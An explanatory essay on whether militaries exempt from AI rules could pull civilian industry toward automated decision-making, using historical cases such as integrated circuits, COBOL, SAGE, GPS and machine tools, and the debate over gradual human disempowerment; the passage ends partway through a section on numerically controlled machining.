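# Military adoption of AI and its pull on civilian automation

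## What would it mean for a military to pull civilian industry toward AI automation?

The United States Department of Defense started the Global Positioning System (GPS) so that its ships, aircraft and weapons could determine their position anywhere on Earth. The department paid for the satellites and chose the signal's design when no civilian company could have justified the expense. Farmers now use the signal to steer tractors, and delivery firms and phone makers depend on it.

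Armed forces are now buying artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that take over decisions people used to make. Lawmakers who restrict what civilian organizations may automate have usually exempted the military. If the GPS pattern repeats with decisions, a military that is free to automate them might lead civilian industry to do the same, and the rules that bind civilian industry might weaken as a result.

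A military pulls civilian industry toward AI automation only to the extent that it causes firms to automate sooner, further, or differently than they otherwise would. Civilian firms have their own reasons to automate, mainly cost, and many would do so even if no military existed.

### Terms

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the concept of the *lead user* in the journal *Management Science* in 1986. A lead user has a need months or years before the rest of the market comes to share it, and stands to gain a great deal from a solution. Manufacturers could learn from such users what to build, and sometimes the users had already built a rough version themselves. The US military was a lead user of satellite positioning. It also bought radar-absorbing paint early, but that did not make it a lead user because airlines never came to need the paint.

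Buying early is different. *Crossing the Technology Adoption Chasm* (Coughlan, Dew and Gates, 2008), a study for the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses the business writer Geoffrey Moore's scheme, in which "early adopters" are the about 13.5 percent of eventual users who put up with an immature product to get ahead of their competitors. An early adopter may simply buy what is already on the market, and a military that does only this adds to sales without changing the product.

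*Spin-off* is the movement of a technology or practice from military to civilian use, as when GPS receivers went from warships into cars. *Spin-on* is movement the other way. Coughlan and colleagues studied a Pentagon program for spin-on. A commercial product could enter the program only if a branch of the armed forces sponsored and funded it. The program's staff then demonstrated the product in defense uses and tried to get it into the Pentagon's formal purchasing process. They aimed to get each technology to soldiers within two to four years but had trouble doing so even after successful demonstrations.

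A *dual-use* technology serves both military and civilian purposes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) uses the example of drone swarms, groups of small aircraft that coordinate by simple local rules. A swarm can search a disaster area for survivors, and much the same swarm can carry out reconnaissance or perhaps help coordinate a strike. Longo warns that data, algorithms and categories carry over between the two uses along with the hardware.

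The US military developed GPS, but commercial companies build most of the strongest AI models, so the usual route begins with spin-on, in which a military adopts civilian technology. The military is then less likely to pass the model itself back to industry than a way of using it, such as procedures for letting it make decisions, staff who have worked that way, and perhaps some evidence of how often it fails.

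*Delegation* means letting a system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. A bank delegates when it has a program, instead of a loan officer, turn applicants down. Delegation is narrower than automation. A welding robot replaces labor, but an engineer still decides where the weld goes. People can also delegate without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they routinely delegate while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. The bank, for example, can raise its approval threshold or switch the program off.

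A *limit on delegation* is a rule that forbids handing certain decisions to AI or requires a person to approve them. For example, a law might let a bank refuse credit only after a loan officer has read the file. A *military exemption* is a clause that excludes military, defense or national-security uses from such a rule. The European Union's AI Act has one, which Besliu (2026) calls sweeping in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*.

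### Five claims that must all hold

The worry that an exempt military would undo civilian limits is really a chain of claims:

1. The exempt military delegates more to AI than civilian organizations may.
2. Its demand changes prices, technical standards, skills or suppliers.
3. Those changes cross into civilian industry.
4. Civilian firms then have more to gain from evading the limits, or from getting them lifted.
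5. The limits give way.

An exemption from a rule doesn't oblige a military to use it. Commanders have reasons to keep people in charge, including the law of war and the fear of killing their own troops, and a defense ministry that struggles to buy new software will not delegate much to it. But rivalry between states encourages delegation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect countries that rely on people for their defense to fall behind countries willing to give AI systems more power, which is a strong incentive to adopt AI early. Longo adds that AI-assisted targeting in recent conflicts has sharply cut the time between collecting data and acting on it, often with little human oversight.

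Military demand must also have effects that outlast the contract. A large order can lower the price of a system for every later buyer, and a ministry's specifications can become the industry standard. Some soldiers and contractors who learn to work with machines that make decisions later take civilian jobs. Military demand may also create companies that would not otherwise exist. It may have none of these effects if military spending is small compared with civilian spending on the same products.

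Whether military influence reaches civilian industry depends a good deal on *shared suppliers*, companies that sell the same or related products to military and civilian customers. Besliu describes two European cases. The Spanish company Indra offers IndraMind both for automating critical defense operations and for modernizing civil infrastructure. Hensoldt has developed mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, but the company told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors have gone into civilian use. So a company can supply both markets, or be able to, before any military technology has moved into civilian use.

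Finally, limits can weaken without being repealed, so a review of the statutes would miss the change. A regulator can stop enforcing a rule, or firms can comply with it in form only. Longo describes how this happens inside organizations, where a principle such as "meaningful human control" turns into logs, checklists and formal sign-offs, which then become prompts on an operator's screen. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or object.

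The argument requires all five claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each claim were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be about 17 percent likely (0.7^5). Even if the argument fails, commercial competition could still wear down the limits without military involvement.

### The tool and the permission to use it

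Talk of military technology "spreading" conflates the spread of a technique with the spread of permission to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually displaces people, borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Roland adds that those who want to go through may hire others to open the door. A military that pays to develop a technique opens a door in this sense, but it does not decide whether an insurance company will use the technique.

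A civilian company that buys a military AI system may be legally barred from using it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that a system built for military purposes comes under the AI Act once anyone uses it, even briefly, for a civilian purpose. The Act's military exemption depends on how the system is used, so it does not transfer to a civilian buyer with the software.

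Still, the tool can put pressure on the rule. Suppose that the law requires a person to decide every insurance claim, that a person costs $12 a claim and that an AI system costs $10. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would save $200,000 by breaking the law. If it reckons on a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine, breaking the law costs it $500,000 on average, so it obeys. Now let military orders bring the price of the system down to $1. The saving rises to $1.1 million and evasion pays, although neither the law nor the fine has changed. In general, evasion pays when

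n(h − m) > pF,

where n is the number of decisions, h and m are the costs of a human and a machine decision, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine. Cheaper machines raise the left side only. The regulator can answer by raising the right side, in this case with a fine above $11 million. These numbers are invented, and real firms also obey the law out of conscience or concern for their reputation. But this is the mechanism by which a technique could wear away a rule without carrying any permission with it.

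Military use of AI can also make civilian use easier to justify, even when civilian firms don't use the military's technology. If generals rely on AI to select targets, a lobbyist may ask how a regulator can forbid a bank from using it to select borrowers. This is a bad argument, because people accept risks in war that they have no reason to accept from a bank, but it can still persuade enough legislators to win a vote.

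GPS is evidence only that techniques spread. A farmer needed no change in the law to steer by satellite.

### Why limit delegation at all?

Some of the reasons are familiar. Machines make mistakes, they can treat people unfairly, and someone ought to answer for the result. Kulveit and colleagues give a less familiar one that would apply even if every AI system did what its operators told it to.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and states serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions need people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Pay for human labor makes up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Once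 machines can do the work, institutions need people less, and people become less able to steer them because much of their leverage came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

The economy as a whole may drift away from what people want even when companies' AIs pursue market share exactly as instructed. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the problem by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, sketches how this might happen through steps that each make sense to the people who take them. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders and rival firms copy it. Some years later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the company's share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

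Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats them risks being overthrown. Kulveit and colleagues think that automating the security forces would weaken that check. If they are right, military exemptions remove the limits in one of the places where they are most needed.

Their remedies include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it, and a limit does much less good if only some countries adopt it. Their concern there is with countries that decline to join, but an exempt military would leave a similar gap inside a country that has joined.

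So far, this argument rests on reasoning and historical analogy rather than measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have lost their authority. It also calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment in military systems, so there is not yet an agreed way to tell how far it has progressed in a given military.

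Several critics are unconvinced. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the machines, and so would collect the income even after wages vanished. Rob Wiblin raised much the same point when interviewing Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud. Davidson also thinks that the heads of leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming and prevent it. He thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI, one that reliably acts in people's interests, might be good, and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

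He calls his notes very rough, and he concedes that a small elite might keep its power while nearly everyone else lost theirs. That is reason enough for most people to want some limits. Ownership may also protect people less than he supposes. If they live on dividends or public payments instead of wages, they depend on the state to protect their property or to pay them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to drift away from human interests too.

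Jedlička makes a sociological objection that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance that counters it, as people notice, organize and fight. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and writers have gone on strike for rules against AI in their trade. On this view, limits on delegation might grow stricter as machines improve, whatever the military does. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so this history is better evidence that people will resist than that the limits will last.

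## Through which channels have military practices reached civilian industry?

Long before AI, armed forces influenced civilian industry in at least five ways. Their orders made new products cheaper, and their contracts supported companies that also sold to civilians. They insisted on common standards, trained people who later took civilian jobs, and ran systems that anyone could use. Most cases involve several of these. The cases below are all American, and most date from the Cold War, when the Pentagon bought a much larger share of the country's electronics than it did later.

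### Orders: integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors (electronic switches) and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the chip separately, in 1958 and 1959. Early chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced. Radio makers had no reason to pay the difference, but missile designers did, because a chip weighed less and had fewer hand-soldered joints that could fail. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use chips in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

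The federal government bought all $4 million worth of the chips that American companies shipped in 1962, 94 percent of the $16 million in 1963 and 85 percent of the $41 million in 1964, according to a table on the website History of Computer Communications. The shares for those three years are estimates by the economist John Tilton. The government's share fell to 72 percent in 1965, 53 percent in 1966, 43 percent in 1967 and 37 percent in 1968. Its purchases still grew every year, reaching $115 million in 1968, but civilian purchases grew faster. "Government" here includes NASA and several other civilian agencies, so the armed forces' share was smaller.

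The usual account of how such orders help later buyers relies on the *learning curve*, the pattern in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Workers get faster, engineers find out why parts fail, and a larger share of each batch works. In symbols,

P = P₁Q^(−b),

where Q is cumulative output, P is the price at that point, P₁ is the price of the first unit and b measures how steeply the price falls. Doubling Q multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts the price by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

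*The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives yearly sales and average prices for the silicon transistor, the chip's immediate predecessor, whose main early customers were also military. With a running total of sales, these figures are enough to estimate the rate at which the price fell as cumulative sales grew.

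| Year | Units sold (millions) | Total since 1957 (millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $17.81 |
| 1958 | 2.1 | 3.1 | $15.57 |
| 1959 | 4.8 | 7.9 | $14.53 |
| 1960 | 8.8 | 16.7 | $11.27 |
| 1961 | 13.0 | 29.7 | $7.48 |
| 1962 | 26.6 | 56.3 | $4.39 |
| 1963 | 50.6 | 106.9 | $2.65 |
| 1964 | 118.1 | 225.0 | $1.46 |
| 1965 | 274.5 | 499.5 | $0.86 |

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, ln P = ln P₁ − b ln Q. The line that best fits the last two columns has b ≈ 0.52, so the price fell by about 30 percent with each doubling of Q. The line accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in ln P.

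The good fit does not prove that learning caused the fall. In 1959 Fairchild developed the planar process, a way of making many transistors at once in flat layers on a slice of silicon, and Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the sharp fall in silicon prices to it. The table supports them, since the price fell only about 7 percent per doubling from 1957 to 1959 but about 41 percent from 1960 to 1965. The 30 percent figure is an average of these two quite different periods. Germanium did not suit the planar process, and the price of germanium transistors fell only about 20 percent per doubling between 1957 and 1965.

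Another difficulty is that almost anything that gets cheaper with time will produce a learning curve if output is growing fast. Suppose prices fall at a steady rate r each year for reasons unrelated to experience, and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g. Then price is proportional to Q^(−r/g), which is the formula above with b = r/g. Cumulative output of silicon transistors doubled about every eleven months over these years, so the effect of experience cannot be separated from the effect of time in these data. Low prices also attract buyers, so the fall in price explains some of the growth in output.

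The average price of transistors can fall even when no individual price does, if the military's share of purchases shrinks. Langlois and Steinmueller report that in the late 1950s military transistors cost four times as much as civilian ones. If the military pays $4 and civilians pay $1, the average price drops from $2.50 to $1.30 when the military's share of units drops from half to a tenth.

Suppose, even so, that learning did cause the fall in prices, and that chip prices fell 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as silicon transistor prices did. By the end of 1964 companies had shipped $61 million worth of chips, $54 million of it to the government. With civilian sales alone, the industry would have been about three doublings behind, and prices would have been about three times as high. By the end of 1968 the government had bought $402 million out of $828 million. Without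 those orders the industry would have been only one doubling behind, with prices about 40 percent higher. This calculation uses dollars instead of units, which exaggerates the government's share because it paid more per chip. It also assumes that civilians would have bought as many chips at the higher prices, which overstates civilian demand. Still, it suggests that early military orders matter a great deal for a few years and then matter less as civilian output accumulates.

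Military orders also affected which semiconductor material prevailed. Germanium was cheaper and easier to work with, so makers of consumer goods preferred it, and European and Japanese companies concentrated on it. The US military wanted silicon because its electrical properties were stable over a wider range of temperatures. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without revenue from military purchases, American companies would probably have developed the technology at the same pace and in the same directions as European and Japanese companies. This judgment is counterfactual, but those companies provide a real comparison.

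Military purchases seem to have done more for the semiconductor industry than military research funding. Langlois and Steinmueller note that private companies made all the major breakthroughs in transistors, partly with military customers in mind. The planar process made obsolete most of the production lines that the military had helped to pay for. In 1959 Western Electric and the established vacuum-tube companies received 78 percent of the government's semiconductor research money, though they made only 37 percent of sales. The military favored these companies much less when it bought products, and newer firms supplied 69 percent of its purchases.

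The military helped those newer firms through *second sourcing*, its policy of requiring a second supplier for a part so that a missile program would not stop if one factory did. A company that invented a useful chip often had to license the design to a competitor, and teach the competitor to make it, before it could win the order. Ruttan (2005), in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, credits the policy with spreading technical knowledge and helping new companies enter the industry. Small inventors often welcomed it because customers were more willing to design a chip into their products if a large company also made it. Other small firms worked as the second source and lived on that income while they built their own market. Civilian buyers later had several competing suppliers where there might have been only one.

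Estimates of the military's share of semiconductor sales at its height differ. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, writes that defense purchases made up almost 80 percent of sales in 1960. Langlois and Steinmueller put all government purchases that year at 48 percent, and Texas Instruments estimated half, so the lower figure is more likely. By 1979 the military's share had fallen to about 10 percent. Chipmakers had begun to design for civilians, and military equipment was falling behind.

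Starting in 1980, the Pentagon tried to regain its influence with a program to develop very fast chips for weapons. It restricted commercial use of the results, fearing that the Soviet Union would copy them, and some chipmakers stayed away partly for that reason. Intel declined to take part and developed a chip with more than a million transistors for the civilian market. Decades earlier, Bell Telephone Laboratories had hurried to announce its invention of the transistor in 1948, partly so that the military would have no time to classify it.

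### Shared suppliers: the Boeing 707

In the late 1940s engineers at Boeing began to consider a jet airliner, but early sales seemed unlikely to repay the cost of developing one. According to Ruttan, an Air Force contract for a jet tanker that could refuel B-52 bombers in flight solved the problem. The work on the tanker also served the airliner that became the Boeing 707. Ruttan describes this as a deliberate Boeing policy of using military contracts to pay for development that it could use in airliners.

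Boeing spent about $16 million of its own money on a prototype aircraft, which flew in 1954, hoping to sell versions to both the Air Force and the airlines. The Air Force then ordered hundreds of tankers. Those orders gave Boeing a trained workforce and a production line, and the Air Force let it build airliners in the same government-owned plant in return for rent. Boeing had hoped to make the tanker and the airliner almost identical, but the airlines wanted a wider cabin, so it had to change the fuselage and lost some of the savings from a shared design.

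Boeing's tanker contract was not essential to building a jet airliner, since its main rival, Douglas, built the DC-8 without one. The DC-8 entered service in 1959, about a year after the 707. The contract helped Boeing reach the market first and overtake Douglas, which had dominated it.

The military's contribution to the engines is harder to dispute, because both airliners used engines derived from a military design. Early military jets burned too much fuel and needed new engines often. Ruttan writes that manufacturers and the armed forces took more than a decade to learn how to build, run and maintain jet engines well enough for airlines to want them. The Air Force paid for much of that learning, and every airliner manufacturer benefited, even those without a contract for a similar aircraft.

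Few dispute that a competition to build an Air Force transport also hastened the development of the large, fuel-efficient engines that the larger Boeing 747 needed. Ruttan writes that Boeing lost the competition in 1965 and started its new airliner from the losing design, but Joe Sutter, the engineer who led the work on the 747, denied that it was a converted transport.

A company may reuse its own military work, as Boeing did, which gives it an advantage over its competitors. Or a component maker may sell everyone a part that the military paid to improve, which changes the whole industry. The military has also pushed its suppliers toward automation directly, as when the Air Force paid for computer-guided machine tools to make aircraft parts.

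### Standards: COBOL and the internet protocols

In the 1950s a program written for one manufacturer's computer usually would not run on another's. The Defense Department owned computers from many manufacturers and had to pay for new programs whenever it changed machines. In 1959 it brought manufacturers and users together at the Pentagon and sponsored a committee to write a common language for business programs. The committee produced COBOL, whose commands resemble formal English. The department then announced that it would buy or lease only computers with a COBOL compiler, which translates COBOL into the machine's own instructions, unless the manufacturer could show that the machine had no use for one.

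This rule applied only to manufacturers that wanted to sell to the Pentagon, and no bank had to use COBOL. But the manufacturers sold the same computers to banks, and once they had paid for a compiler, they had little reason not to offer it to everyone. IBM had been promoting its own language but gave it up for COBOL in 1962. COBOL became dominant in business because banks and insurers then chose to use it. It came with the machine, it made changing suppliers easier, and they could hire people who already knew it.

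Many organizations have never managed to stop using COBOL. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew the language, because a surge in unemployment claims had overwhelmed a state computer system that still ran on it.

The internet also began with a buyer that could require others to join. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted to link the computers at the universities and laboratories it supported into a network, the ARPANET. Several researchers resisted, but Ruttan notes that they all depended on ARPA for money, so its program manager Lawrence Roberts could require them to connect. In 1982 the Defense Department adopted TCP/IP, a newer set of rules for passing messages between networks, as its standard, and from January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to use it. The defense agency that ran the network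 also set up a $20 million fund to support the transition.

The mandate covered a few hundred computers. TCP/IP spread further because ARPA had paid for a version in Berkeley Unix, an operating system that universities could get cheaply, and because nobody needed a license to use the protocols. The National Science Foundation chose TCP/IP in the mid-1980s for the network it built for researchers, and computer makers added it to their products. By 1990 it was available for nearly every computer on the American market. Ruttan adds that neither the ARPANET's sponsors nor its designers had expected people to use the network mainly for personal and commercial e-mail.

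The US government also tried to impose standards that civilians ignored. From 1990 it told its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, an internationally backed set of network rules that competed with TCP/IP. Most users stuck with TCP/IP, which already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The Pentagon had similar trouble with Ada, a programming language it had commissioned for its own software. It began to require Ada across the board in 1991 and ended the requirement in 1997. Civilian developers in aviation and railways adopted Ada, but few others did.

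A large buyer's insistence was therefore not enough. Manufacturers could meet the COBOL rule by adding something useful to machines they already sold to everyone. OSI offered most users little they did not already have, and Ada's strengths mattered mainly to people writing software for aircraft and other machines that must not fail. This suggests that a military standard for AI systems, such as a format for recording who approved a decision, would spread to civilian products if suppliers found it cheaper to build one version for both markets and civilian customers wanted it or at least did not mind it.

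### People: from SAGE to SABRE

During the 1950s the Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. SAGE collected radar reports, picked out hostile aircraft and helped choose interceptors. It had to do this while the aircraft were in flight, with several computers working together. Ruttan counts 54 computers that IBM built for it. The system was semi-automatic because the computer tracked the aircraft and worked out where an interceptor should fly, while officers at screens decided whether to send one.

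Few people in the United States could write large programs when work on SAGE began, so the Air Force's contractors had to hire people with the right aptitude and train them. The most important of these contractors was the System Development Corporation, which split off from the RAND research institute in 1957. Many of its programmers later left for companies that paid better. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran 2007), a student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a remark that any large data-processing job in the 1970s would quite likely include a SAGE veteran. The remark is an impression rather than a count, but it is plausible because the field had started so small.

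The best-known civilian descendant of SAGE is SABRE, the reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines and completed in 1964. Its name echoes that of SAGE. Clerks in many cities needed to know at once whether a seat was free, and the system had to keep them from selling it twice. Both SAGE and SABRE connected many terminals over telephone lines to a central computer that had to answer within seconds and keep running, and in both IBM used two computers, with one ready to take over from the other. IBM already had staff who had learned to solve these problems at the Air Force's expense.

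American Airlines would have wanted SABRE even without SAGE. It had used machines to keep track of seats since the 1940s, and its clerks could not keep up as air travel grew. But without SAGE it would probably have waited longer or paid more, because IBM would have had to learn how to build such a system while building it.

People who change jobs bring methods with them as well as skills. SAGE's designers divided the work between the computer and its operators, and IBM's engineers made a similar division in SABRE, where the computer kept the record of seats and a clerk dealt with the passenger. If soldiers and contractors get used to systems in which the machine decides and a person watches, they may treat that division as normal when they design civilian systems. The SAGE case makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because engineers without SAGE experience might have divided the work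 in the same way.

### Shared infrastructure: GPS

Farmers can steer by GPS without buying anything from the military. The satellites broadcast the time and their own positions, and a receiver can calculate its location from the signals of four satellites. Additional receivers cost the Air Force nothing, so the military's only reason to exclude civilians was that an enemy could also use the signal.

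GPS satellites broadcast two sets of signals. The military encrypted the more precise set for its own use, left the other open, and published a description of it that any company could use to build a receiver. In September 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, the US government approved GPS for navigation on commercial aircraft. But the military also deliberately degraded the open signal, a practice called selective availability, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 meters.

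An error of that size hardly matters to a ship in mid-ocean, but it puts a car on the wrong street. Engineers soon found that a station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard set up a chain of these stations to remove the error that another part of the government was adding. Ruttan lists uses that were already common by the mid-1990s, including landing aircraft in bad weather, fertilizing fields, and tracking trains and trucks. In May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation, which widened this existing market by making civilian receivers accurate to about 20 meters or better overnight, without corrections.

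Civilian GPS users still depend on US military decisions. In 2005, Ruttan reported considerable doubt that the Pentagon would invest enough to keep up with commercial demand. The European Union had decided two years earlier to build its own satellite system, Galileo, for strategic and commercial reasons.

### Logistics: containers to Vietnam

When the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965, supplies arrived faster than the ports could unload them, and ships waited offshore for weeks. Malcom McLean's company, Sea-Land, had carried goods between American ports since 1956 in steel boxes the size of a truck trailer. A crane could lift each box from the ship straight onto a truck, so longshoremen no longer had to handle every crate. The military hired Sea-Land to relieve the congestion, and in 1967 the company began regular container service to Vietnam, with its own cranes and trucks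 at the port of Cam Ranh Bay.

The contract mattered for civilian trade because the military paid for the whole trip and the ships came back almost empty. Any cargo Sea-Land picked up on the way home was nearly pure profit, so in 1968 it began to stop in Japan, where factories were making more and more goods for American shops. An ordinary shipping company would have needed enough freight in both directions to open such a route.

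Through its Vietnam contract, the army gave Sea-Land a cheap way into the Pacific route and showed, under bad conditions, that containers worked. The war probably did not create container trade across the Pacific, since Matson, a rival that mainly served Hawaii, started its own container service to Japan in 1967 without a Vietnam contract. The military contract also did not make Sea-Land's equipment the standard. Its boxes were 35 feet long, and the industry settled on lengths of 20 and 40 feet.

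### Lock-in: the light-water reactor

Civilian industry sometimes inherits a design that the military chose for its own reasons. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry off heat and to slow down neutrons. In 1950 the US Navy chose this design for its first nuclear submarine, which needed a compact reactor. When the government then wanted a civilian power station, the design was ready, and the Atomic Energy Commission used it for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Ruttan calls the choice at Shippingport a direct consequence of the Navy's decision.

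In 1962 the United States had seven prototype power plants running, with various coolants and moderators. By the middle of the decade the experiments were over, and two kinds of light-water reactor, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric, had become the industry standard. The electric utilities did little nuclear research of their own, and Ruttan writes that they assumed a reactor was just another way to boil water.

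*Lock-in* occurs when an early design persists because later users have built around it, whether or not it is the best one. A learning curve can produce it without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two designs both get 30 percent cheaper with each doubling of output. The first unit of design A costs $100 million, and the first unit of design B, which is better, would cost $80 million. If the military has already bought eight units of A, its price has fallen to about $34 million. A sensible buyer will then choose A over an $80 million first unit of B, even though B would cost only $27 million after eight units. Each new sale of A widens the price gap.

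After inflation, the cost of building American reactors quadrupled in little more than a decade, and Ruttan notes that utilities ordered no new plants after 1978. So low cost cannot explain why the light-water design stayed in place. It had trained staff, established suppliers and operating experience from the Navy, while its competitors would have had to build these up from nothing. Ruttan cites the economists Robin Cowan and Brian Arthur, who treat the case as an example of *path dependence*, in which early events decide a later outcome. On their account, the industry committed to light-water reactors before the alternatives had time to become workable.

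None of this proves that another design would have done better. Britain built gas-cooled reactors, ran into severe delays and cost overruns, and later bought a light-water plant. But Canada developed a heavy-water reactor and has kept it, which shows that a country with its own program could avoid the American choice.

The same could happen with how people approve a machine's decisions. A military that needs speed might choose a screen with one recommendation and one button to accept it. If contractors build software, training and procedures around that screen, a hospital or insurer that later buys a related product would get the screen too, even though it has time for something better.

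### Would it have happened anyway?

Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, made the broadest case that civilian industry owes its technology to the military. In 2005 he reviewed aircraft, nuclear power, computers, the internet and the space industries, and concluded that commercial development of each would have come substantially later without military research and purchases. He said in a 2006 lecture that his earlier book on technology and growth used several of the same examples but gave little attention to the military's role.

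Ruttan's conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. The computer is the only technology for which he gives a length of delay. He cites the historian Paul Edwards and the economist Kenneth Flamm, who argue that military support brought modern computing forward by at least a decade. That figure is the judgment of scholars who know the records, not the result of a calculation. Ruttan then infers that without that support, computers would not have made their major contribution to American growth until the twenty-first century. Ran reports Flamm's finding that 19 of 25 major innovations in computing were first sold to the government. This is a measurement, but other customers might have bought the same products a year later.

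Ruttan cites an estimate by the economists Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin that the internet might add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. That estimate doesn't measure how much of the internet depended on the military. For the military's part, Ruttan offers what he calls his own estimate, that without ARPA and the earlier support for computers he could not yet have sent his manuscript to the publisher by e-mail. This is an informed opinion, which he supports by observing that no other organization was prepared to pay for such work on ARPA's scale, and AT&T did decline to take over the network in the 1970s. But France's state telephone company put simple computer terminals into millions of homes during the 1980s without ARPA, so some kind of public network would probably have appeared, though the telephone company might have controlled what people could do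 on it.

His strongest claim is that nuclear power would not have developed at all. This too is opinion, but readers can check each step of his argument. He argues that without the threat of a German bomb there would have been no Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic weapons. Without that program the government would not have built uranium enrichment plants, and without enriched uranium there would probably have been no nuclear submarines or light-water power stations. Chauncey Starr, an experienced observer of the industry, speculated that scientists would have built only small reactors to make isotopes for medicine and manufacturing.

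Ruttan is less definite about aircraft. He writes that airliners would have developed much more slowly between the wars and that jets would have arrived much later, but he doesn't say how much slower or later. He leaves open whether the airlines would have had an aircraft as good as the Douglas DC-3 before the Second World War. Douglas built 10,926 DC-3s, and 10,123 of them went to the military, but most of those were ordered during the war, when the design already existed.

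The general argument is weakened by Ruttan's choice of technologies that turned out to matter, because a list of successes does not show how often military funding produces nothing of civilian use. Civilians also did some of these things early. In 1951 J. Lyons, a British company that ran tea shops, was using a computer it had built to do its bakery accounts. But Lyons had copied much of the machine from a computer at Cambridge University, whose designer, Maurice Wilkes, had learned the principles at a summer course in Philadelphia given by the group that built the ENIAC computer for the US Army.

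Ruttan also doubted that military purchases would again be an important source of such technologies. He acknowledged that almost nobody had calculated whether the military programs were worth their cost as a way of developing civilian technology. The engineers who built SAGE and the Minuteman would otherwise have worked on other projects, possibly civilian ones. Case histories cannot measure the value of that forgone work, so economists have turned to statistics from many industries and countries.

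## Has a military buyer ever pushed civilian industry into automation itself?

The closest precedent is the numerically controlled machine tool. Machine tools are the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal into parts, and factories need them to make almost every other machine. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid to develop machine tools controlled by coded instructions instead of by a machinist, then ordered about a hundred of them for its suppliers' factories. Unlike SAGE and GPS, which gave civilians new products and services, this was a military effort to automate a skilled trade. The fullest account is *Forces of Production* by the historian David Noble (2011), which was first published in 1984 and drew immediate objections.

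### How a machinist's work became a tape

A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning tool while a table moves the metal past it. In the 1940s an engineer's drawing specified the finished part, but the machinist decided how to make it. He chose the order of the cuts, the speed of the tool and the *feed*, which is how fast the metal moved past the tool. He turned handwheels to move the table, and changed the settings if the tool wore down or the metal was harder than usual.

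John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, found a way to spare the machinist some of these decisions. He needed templates with an exact curve, and his engineer Frank Stulen used punched-card calculating machines to work out 200 points along it. According to MIT Technology Review, a machinist drilled a hole at each point, and the holes overlapped so closely that nobody had to trace or cut the curve afterwards. The machinist only had to move the table to the next pair of numbers and drill. Parsons realized that a motor could do this if it took the numbers from punched cards.

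*Computer Control of Machine Tools* (Reynolds, 1958), a prize-winning student paper, describes the routine engineers had by then for turning a design into instructions for a milling machine. A designer specified the part by points measured from fixed axes instead of by lengths and radii. Someone wrote these points on a planning sheet in the order in which the tool would reach them, with a speed and feed for each stretch. A typist copied the sheet on a machine that punched the same data into paper tape. A computer read that tape, calculated the tool's path and produced a second tape, which went into a control unit beside the milling machine.

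The computer had to calculate a path because a cutting tool has width. If the tool has radius r, its center must stay a distance r from the edge of the part. Where the edge runs at an angle θ to the x-axis and the tool is on its left, the point (x, y) on the edge corresponds to the point

(x − r sin θ, y + r cos θ)

on the path of the tool's center. On a curve θ keeps changing, so the computer had to repeat the calculation for many points.

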